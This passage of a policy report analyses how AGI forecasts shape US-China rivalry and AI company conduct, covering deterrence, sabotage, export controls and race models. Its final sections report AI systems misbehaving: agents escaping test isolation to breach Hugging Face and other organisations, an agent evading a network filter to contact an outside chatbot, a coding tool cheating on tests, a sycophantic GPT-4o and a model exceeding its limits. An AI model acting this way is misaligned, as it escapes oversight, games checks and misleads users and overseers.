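Nuclear powers can still fight each other. Fearon compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which they bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares most about the dispute has an advantage even if its army is weaker. Since China would care more about its own survival than the United States would care about ending it, China could always accept more risk.

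AGI could change this only by making a disarming first strike possible or providing an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder with decoys. A cyberattack on the defender's communications might work, but probably not for long.

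Defence is harder still, because the attacker can use more missiles, add decoys, or choose weapons that avoid the defences. Russia has already developed one such weapon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow, since no defence would then be possible and policy would be pointless. He calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. Anyone who really expected AGI to have such powers should want to destroy all advanced AI work at once, including their own country's, rather than race to build it, because no government could be trusted with it.

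He accepts that the first state to use AGI well in ordinary warfare might seize disputed territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and that new threats to nuclear forces could start an arms race. But he is more worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, which the United States and China both have reason to prevent.

### How far the reply goes

In the earlier illustration, the declining side was left with nothing after the power shift (w2 = 0), and fighting was better than waiting if the annual hazard was above about 17 per cent. In effect, Fearon argues that a nuclear arsenal keeps w2 well above zero. If w2 were 0.3, the hazard would have to exceed about 67 per cent. Among the forecasts compared in the previous section, only the AI Futures Project's could imply a hazard that high. If w2 were 0.4, the same as the value of fighting now, no hazard would be high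 enough to make fighting better than waiting. The risk of nuclear escalation would also lower the value of fighting now below 0.4.

Fearon makes a strong case that China could avoid being conquered, but a weaker case that it could avoid other losses. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it stops being a great power, even if the Communist Party stays in control. North Korea, for example, is safe from invasion but poor and isolated. China's leaders might find a similar future intolerable, and might think an attack on American AI was worth the risk if it could prevent that future.

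They might also worry more about losing control at home than about invasion. Fearon expects AI propaganda to cause more distrust and division, but thinks it is fanciful that AGI could make most of a population believe whatever its owner wanted. If he is wrong about that, nuclear weapons would be of little use.

Besides making a preventive war unnecessary, nuclear weapons may make limited sabotage safer for the state that attempts it. If China hacked an American AI company, Washington would hesitate to respond with force because of China's arsenal.

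### When leaders believe otherwise

Fearon's reply concerns what AGI could really do, but, as Mueller argues, leaders act on what they expect it to do. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack even if Fearon was right that it never could. Brundage similarly warns that a state in this position might feel an "imperative to strike first".

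Mueller points to Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war with the United States in 1941 because the alternative seemed worse. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel the same way. A false forecast can also lead to an attack, as it did in Iraq in 2003.

Fearon doubts that a leader who expected a first strike to work would launch one out of the blue, because the plan would still be complex and untested and the gains would rarely be worth the risk. He sees more danger in a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side fears that the other will strike first. This is pre-emption in the strict sense, and AI would make the danger worse by making both sides less sure of their weapons.

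False beliefs can also prevent an attack. A leader who overestimates AGI may also overestimate how well the rival can already defend itself, or how quickly it would recover. Mueller's point is that being right about AGI is not enough, because Beijing and Washington have to be persuaded too. This does not imply that an attack is likely. He notes that wars between states are rare, even though hostility between them is common, because leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large.

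### From hidden sabotage to open strikes

Mueller classifies preventive attacks by target and method. An attacker could target the AI models themselves, the people who build or finance them, or equipment such as chip factories, data centres and power supplies. Methods include cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, missile strikes, threats and propaganda.

He also distinguishes attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state has little reason to fear retaliation for an attack it expects to keep hidden. Attacks that are easy to hide will probably do less damage, which makes them less appealing, but some are cheap enough to be worth trying anyway.

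Mueller expects great-power wars to remain easier to deter than smaller attacks. This may partly explain why Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance of a serious attack, while Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely. A government could sabotage a rival's AI for months without either side treating it as a war, though the sabotage might still lead to one if the victim discovered who was responsible.

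Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon data centres in March 2026 show that a government will sometimes openly attack commercial computing infrastructure. Delaney had described such strikes as far outside the normal rules between states, and the attack casts some doubt on that description. But Iran was already at war, had no nuclear weapons and was not trying to slow anyone's progress towards AGI. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether China would start a war because of an AI forecast.

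Mueller points out that a country might attack AI facilities during a war that began for other reasons, such as one over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once such a war had started. A forecast that AGI was close could then move data centres up the list of targets, even if it had not caused the war.

### Three ways to discourage an attack

Mueller describes three ways to persuade a rival not to attack. One is denial, which uses protection, concealment and spare capacity to make an attack unlikely to work. Most of these measures do not threaten anyone, but they can slow the AI work they protect. The sooner a government expects AGI, the less willing it may be to accept that delay. Denial can also include attacking the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, which might start the war that denial was supposed to prevent.

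Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate for an attack. It may be cheaper than defence, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces, but the threat has to be credible. Few people would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a hacked data centre. Retaliating only against the rival's AI programme might not work either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome damage to both programmes.

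A government can make a threat more specific by drawing a red line, though a rival may then feel free to do anything just short of it. Brundage would tie threats to published safety standards. A coalition of states would first agree on the standards and would consider force only in extreme cases against a project that broke them. If both sides could agree where to draw the line, it would be clearer than one based on a fear of falling behind.

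The location of data centres shows how deterring an attack can conflict with limiting its harm. Mueller notes that placing possible targets near civilians can make retaliation seem more certain, because an attack would kill more people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. That would keep an attack limited, but also make it easier to contemplate.

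Inducement means making peace more attractive. The two countries could share some AI technology or let each other inspect their projects. One could even leave its own AI exposed to attack so that the other felt safer. Mueller thinks this would be hard for the United States, whose AI industry is large and privately owned. Rewards also work best when they continue only as long as the other side keeps its promises, because a single gift gives it no reason to keep them.

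A government cannot both fully protect its AI and leave it vulnerable, so Mueller favours measures that help without undermining other measures, such as building spare capacity and getting better at identifying attackers. He also advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military power if its rival feels insecure. The US government could follow this advice, but AI companies have more influence over what people believe about AGI, and they want to impress investors.

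### When one state is close to AGI

Stokes's CNAS report divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Pressure for a preventive attack should be strongest in the two middle phases. MAIM is mostly about a country on the cusp, while Burdette and Demelash worry more about what happens after one country succeeds.

Stokes's proposed exercise on when and how the United States might stop China is most relevant to the second phase. He also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. This tracking would have to come first, because officials could not otherwise tell which phase they were in. Even then, he warns, the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

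An exercise could make officials more cautious, for example by showing them that a strike would gain little time. But preparing for a strike may also convince Beijing that conflict is unavoidable, a belief that is one of the four variables Burdette and Demelash connect with preventive war. Stokes also wants AGI on the agenda of the diplomatic channels he recommends. In May 2026, three months before his report appeared, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up a channel on AI.

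## Measures short of force: export controls, crash programmes and agreed slowdowns

A government that takes a forecast seriously has milder options than sabotage. It can block chip sales to its rival, speed up its own programme, promise not to abuse a lead, or negotiate a joint slowdown. Which of these is worth trying depends on the forecast date, because some take longer to work than others.

### Denying chips now or chipmaking later

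A ban on selling advanced chips reduces a rival's computing power almost at once. It also gives the rival's companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, who then gain money and experience. If the dangerous capability is two years away, those chipmakers will probably improve too late to matter. If it is ten years away, the rival may have its own supply by then, and the exporter will have lost both the sales and the leverage.

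As an invented example, suppose China would have 70 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States if it could buy chips freely. Chip controls reduce this to 30 per cent, but Chinese chipmakers then add 7 percentage points a year. Controls on chipmaking equipment cut that gain to 3 points a year.

| Capability arrives in | No controls | Chip controls only | Chip and equipment controls |
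|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 70% | 44% | 36% |
| 5 years | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| 10 years | 70% | 100% | 60% |

If advanced AI is two years away, chip controls do the most to limit China's computing power. After about six years, chip controls alone leave China with more computing power than free trade would have, and only controls on chipmaking equipment still limit it. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, who want both controls because restricting chips limits what China can acquire today, while restricting equipment limits what it can produce for years to come. Using both is sensible for a government that does not know when advanced AI will arrive.

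Others base their case on a particular period. Anthropic's case for tight controls assumes that transformative AI arrives by 2028. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead argues for extending the American lead to buy time to manage AI's risks and to gain leverage over China. On the other side, HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Those sales would come too late to help China keep up if AI can replace human AI researchers in 2027, but China would have two decades to benefit from them if AGI arrives around 2050. Trump's rule would be the same in both cases because it depends only on the chip's age.

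The United States has both loosened and tightened its export controls. Earlier in 2026 the government began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Egan and James Sanders objected that this threatened one of American AI's main advantages over Chinese AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

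CNAS finds that export controls have left China short of computing power, but that Chinese developers have partly made up for it through "adversarial distillation", extracting the abilities of American models without permission. If China's best models are only a few months behind, as The Cipher Brief claims, the controls have delayed China by much less than one would expect from the shortage of chips. The shortage could still matter later, when a country needs chips to run millions of copies of a model.

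China has also bought few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". A government that expected AGI in 2027 would have good reason to buy every chip it could, so the weak demand may mean Beijing expects a longer contest. It could also mean Beijing distrusts American chips or expects Washington to cut off the supply.

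Controls strain diplomatic relations too. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was to expire later that month. Controls can also strengthen the motive for preventive action, because they make the United States more likely to reach a dangerous capability alone. Washington could offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese restraint, but this runs into the commitment problem, since China could keep the chips and break its promise.

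### Speeding up

A government can also accelerate its own programme. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this choice for RAND as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing what the other will choose. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

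- A is what the first country gains from AGI.
- B is what the other country gains, since it can adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. It is always below one half.
- c is the harm to both countries if either of them accelerates.

Two countries at the same pace have an equal chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) on average, but loses c.

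Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then brings an average gain of 16. If c is 10, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had at the baseline pace. If c is 20, they face a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate first but each would accelerate if it expected the other to. The cautious outcome is stable once both countries reach it, so the problem is to convince each that the other will be cautious.

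A country in this model always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because the model assumes it suffers the full harm from its rival's haste even if it stays careful and wins. That assumption is questionable. If the harm came only when a hasty country won, a careful country would make the world safer by staying in the race. With the same numbers, it would then do better to stay careful, even against an accelerating rival, if c were above about 53.

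The model also shows how the date matters. Abraham and colleagues let the two countries play over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. If a round lasts a year, this chance is the annual hazard, h. In each year without AGI, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. These are C each if both keep to the baseline pace, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, both can stay at the baseline pace when

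h / (1 − h) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but this is true only if the gain from accelerating is larger than the shared harm. With c at 10 and ordinary returns 1 a year higher at the baseline pace, cooperation can last if the hazard is below about 14 per cent. With c at 20 and ordinary returns 1 a year higher under acceleration, cooperation can last only if the hazard is above 20 per cent, because only the fear of AGI stops either country from accelerating, and a distant AGI is not frightening enough. A near date therefore makes cooperation harder between governments that mostly fear losing the race and easier between those that mostly fear the technology.

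Countries that can observe each other can also each threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is far off, because the cheater would lose the benefits of cooperation for many years. If AGI is a year away, the race may be over before the punishment hurts.

In the model, a crash programme changes who is likely to win but not how soon AGI arrives. This omission is important because a real crash programme would probably bring the date forward for everyone. The two countries in the model also have the same payoffs and beliefs, whereas FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), a workshop summary, reports that panellists warned against treating the competition with China as a simple or symmetric race.

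In the simplest version of Philip Root's 2026 model for RAND, two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes them more competitive. The outlook improves when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, or AI that does not do what its developers intended. These could make cooperation on non-proliferation worthwhile. Root disagrees with Abraham's team about whether repeated play helps, but in both models a large enough shared danger can make cooperation rational. Neither model estimates how large the danger is.

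### What people advised with a year to go

RAND has also asked people what they would do if AGI were expected soon, in an exercise called Two Moonshots that it ran six times. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learnt that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

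Predd and colleagues report that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Participants often suggested capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also saw opportunities to share sensitive or even classified data with the companies.

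The exercise produced the same division as the models. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same 12-month deadline, so their recommendations did not depend on the date alone.

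Participants also had to judge whether China's deadline and the company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI brings a lasting advantage. Girven, who describes the series in a RAND newsletter, values the exercises as evidence of how people reason under deep uncertainty. Six discussions cannot show what a president would do, especially since the scenario included a deadline that real intelligence agencies might never discover.

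### Promising not to abuse a lead

If a rival's fear is the problem, the leading country can try to reduce it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They claim only that other governments may expect AI to make this easy, not that it will. Those governments may also see little difference between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power.

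They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. First, a financial penalty or loss of reputation that would deter Washington today might seem trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious as more becomes possible.

Most ways of showing good faith do not overcome both problems. An expensive peaceful gesture proves little, because an aggressive government would also pay for one to avoid an attack while it built up its lead, and it would have even more to gain than a peaceful government. A public pledge puts the country's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

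Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word, which would give even a selfish government a reason to comply. However, the assets might have to be worth more than dominating the world, and the idea has little precedent. The assets would also need a holder that a dominant United States could not overpower.

The strongest promise would make the harmful action impossible. American companies could build AI that refuses to help attack or undermine another country. But researchers do not know how to make AI refuse reliably, and China would have to be sure that no secret model lacked the safeguard. AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons. Each model would also have to pass the safeguard on to the models it helped build. Chips that enforce such limits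 might take several years to develop, too late for a danger that arrives in 2027.

Patell and Guest therefore think the promise is very hard to make credible if the United States alone is certain to gain overwhelming power. Making it credible is easier if China doubts that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. If China expects to catch up eventually, the promise also needs to last only until then. They suggest combining several imperfect measures, such as regular diplomacy, rules in the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and legal limits on government use of AI.

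Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the rising side promises to leave its rival 0.4 of the stake after the power shift, and that the rival would otherwise get nothing. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the promise will hold, the hazard needed to justify an attack doubles, as it did with the alliance. If the hazard is already 50 per cent, the rival would need to think the promise had about a two-in-three chance of holding in order to hold off attacking. A nearer date therefore calls for a more believable promise and leaves less time to make it believable.

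If AGI arrives soon, there is less time for intentions to change first. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in November 2026 that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if AGI arrives in 2032, a different president will decide what to do with it.

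### Living with a rival's lead

Two strategies from RAND researchers rely less on promises. Michael Mazarr's *Resilient Equilibrium*, which he sets out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does begin with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr admits that these would not be enough by themselves, because the two countries trust each other too little. He adds three other elements:

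- better intelligence on China's AI progress and on accidents and misuse
- continued investment, so that the United States does not fall decisively behind
- resilience, from stronger computer security to plans for keeping essential services running during an attack

Resilience is the most important part of the strategy because it does not depend on the rival keeping its word. If each country can survive an attack and retaliate, it has less to fear from a rival with better AI. In the illustration, this improves the weaker side's expected outcome after the power shift. The investment is more awkward because American spending to avoid falling behind may look to Beijing like an attempt to win.

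Mazarr avoids much of the commitment problem by assuming that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. In Powell's theory, a slow shift in power leaves room for a new bargain at each step. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change this, and that leaders might act on a belief in one even if none existed. His strategy is therefore most convincing when leaders do not expect a sudden change on a known date.

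Frelinger and Mueller intend their Rideout strategy to work whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to attack and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could cope even if a rival gained an advantage. The strategy is the most direct answer to the commitment problem, because a country that can survive its rival's lead does not need to believe its rival's promises.

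The main difficulty is time. A government can start hardening its power supplies and computer networks without knowing when AGI will arrive, and much of the work would be useful anyway. But if AGI is only a year away, the government may finish very little of it and may not know which weapons to prepare for. If AGI is further off, the government has more time, but ministers may prefer to spend the money on something more urgent.

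### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI, four months after Trump and Xi asked their representatives to set up a channel on the subject. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

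The American name for it, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese statement referred simply to AI. Neither government had accepted a forecast that superintelligence was near.

Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep people in control, and avoid misunderstandings. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

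Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

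China described the agreement differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the US government has not explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more military decisions, but TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

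None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the new American chip rule took effect and Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes several analysts who saw few concrete American gains. One of them, the Taiwanese analyst Kuo Yu-jen, thinks Xi got what he wanted, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

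The agreements may still be useful. A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Neither side has to give up any power for it, so the commitment problem hardly arises. That also helps explain why the two governments could agree on it so quickly.

### Whether a near date makes a slowdown easier

A slowdown would be much harder to agree on, because each country would have to trust the other not to continue in secret. The temptation to cheat is probably greatest close to AGI, when the rival has the least time to notice. If both countries stop three years from AGI, a cheater needs about three years to get there, but if they stop three months away, it needs only three months. Iran's short breakout time created the same problem for anyone trying to restrain its nuclear programme.

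A near date also leaves less time to build the tools for checking an agreement. Noahpinion recommends developing them now, so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement later. This makes sense even for a government that does not want a slowdown yet.

On the other hand, a government that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to accept limits. The September announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules on AI, which suggests that alarm can at least get the two governments talking. But a nearer date helps only if both governments fear AGI itself more than losing the race, as the RAND model implies. The country in the lead may be especially reluctant to stop if it thinks it is about to win.

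The two governments may also expect different dates, which affects what they could agree on. A Chinese government that thought superintelligence was far off would give up little by agreeing to ban it. It would be much less willing to limit large data centres, because it would want them for its factories, offices and armed forces. An American government that expected superintelligence in 2027 would want the limits on data centres most of all, because a ban without them would be very hard to check.

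## How expected dates push AI companies

A company that expects a rival to reach a dangerous capability first has fewer options than a government. It cannot bomb the rival's data centres or ban chip sales to it, though it can lobby a government to restrict foreign competitors, as Anthropic has done over chips for China. If it expects the capability soon, it may speed up its own work in the hope of arriving first, or take precautions before anyone has proved that a danger exists. These responses often conflict, because a company can't use the same staff and chips to test its current model and build the next one at the same time.

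### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to move faster, and later researchers have built on its short model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

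A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance when

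s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and s cannot exceed 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when capability matters less compared with cutting corners.

*Racing to the Precipice* has a surprising result about information. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
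|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks, because it is unlikely to win any other way. If every team knows where the others stand, the leader can be careful and still win only when it is well ahead. With an enmity of 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the next team's chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

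In this model, ignorance never makes the race more dangerous, but full information is not always the most dangerous condition. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, the race is safer if every team's position is public than if each team knows only its own.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the best score always wins, so even a tiny lead settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They model two states, but the reasoning also applies to companies. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. When m is 0, both competitors have an equal chance, and at very high values the better performer is sure to win. When m is 6, a competitor has about a 65 per cent chance of winning if its lead equals what it would gain by giving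 up a tenth of the safety it could give up.

This partly reverses the result on information. When everyone's capabilities are published, competitors who learn they are far apart relax, and those who learn they are close cut corners. The second effect is stronger if a small lead guarantees victory. If luck matters more, cutting corners gains little and openness makes the race safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch between these outcomes comes at a decisiveness of 6.

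They expect decisiveness to be high when competitors believe that progress will be fast and know which steps remain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, although some of its scientists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. The forecast may not explain this haste, because the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which was reason enough to hurry. If their account is right, a confident forecast of a near date can itself tempt companies to take less care, even if none of them has gained on the others.

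*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The players had no investors, regulators or reputation to think about, so the results are little evidence of how far a company would go. They fit the prediction that weak competitors take risks better than they fit the hope that those who fall far behind will give up.

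### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also finds that outside experts typically got a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

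Brundage accepts that tests have become shorter partly because companies have become better at testing. But he argues that if that were the whole explanation, companies would also be fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's coding tool cheated on programming problems. He sees a similar mismatch in security, where companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years but were years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state hackers.

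Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The change makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, since stopping alone would let them take the lead. But Armstrong and colleagues expect the leader to take the least care in a close race, so the new policy removes the pledge where it would have mattered most. Anthropic's response to a danger now also depends on its estimate of a rival's progress. If it overestimates that progress, it will keep going when it could safely have paused.

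### A promise with a two-year trigger

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a rare example of a company rule triggered by a timeline. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

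In principle, the clause would help by removing a competitor and reducing enmity just as the race became most dangerous. Both changes make a disaster less likely in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who advise encouraging teams to merge.

The trigger is hard to apply. It amounts to about a 29 per cent chance of success each year, and some forecasts made in 2026 are higher, but most of them cover the whole field rather than one company. If any of five companies might build AGI by the end of 2028, there could be an even chance that one of them succeeds while each company's own chance is below 50 per cent. OpenAI would need a forecast for a particular rival, and that rival would have the best evidence for it.

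The November forecasts based on METR's study of Anthropic come closest to meeting the clause's condition, but they are about AI that can replace human AI researchers, while the charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could also cite its own target date for an automated AI researcher to argue that it is just as close, or argue that Anthropic is not sufficiently "value-aligned". And if Brockman is right that AGI arrived in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, no other project can reach it before OpenAI.

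OpenAI's charter leaves the decision to the company, which would lose the most by applying the clause. An outside panel could make the forecast instead, using confidential evidence from each company.

### Precautions before proof

Companies have been more willing to act early when they can do so without giving up the race. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level, each with its own safeguards. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber danger as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

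Under a rule like this, the company applies the safeguards unless tests can show that the model is safe enough, rather than waiting for tests to prove it dangerous. This makes sense when an unnecessary safeguard does far less harm than a missing one. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the safeguard that prevents it, the safeguard is worth having whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 per cent. The rule's weakness is that the company also decides which tests are good enough to rule out the danger.

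None of this requires a date, because the uncertainty concerns a model that already exists. Dates matter for safeguards that take time to build. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. A company that needed six months to secure its computers would have finished about a month before Critical if it had started when its model reached High. If it had expected the next level to take two years, it would probably have started too late.

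Companies can also use the time to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had models as good. OpenAI has similarly limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

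The value of a head start depends on how soon rivals catch up. Suppose defenders repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. If rivals match the model after nine months, defenders will have repaired about 61 per cent of the flaws. If rivals need only three months, defenders will have repaired about 27 per cent. If a company expects nine months and gets three, most of the flaws will remain, though the repairs already made are still useful.

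Giving defenders a head start is one of the least risky ways to act early, because it threatens no rival and can be worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. Its main drawback is that a company has to choose whom to help. Organisations outside the programme remain exposed and may not hear about a flaw until someone publishes the fix, which can also show attackers where to look.

### Pauses after something went wrong

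The best-known pauses of 2026 followed security breaches and had little to do with forecasts. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

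On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These were responses to events that had already happened, so even someone who gave no weight to AI forecasts could have supported all of them. Such evidence is also harder to dispute than a predicted date, so it is easier to use to justify a pause to investors and staff. But it arrives only after a failure, and the next failure may be worse.

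The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between, because OpenAI had evidence about this particular model but did not wait for it to harm the public. The company cancelled the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

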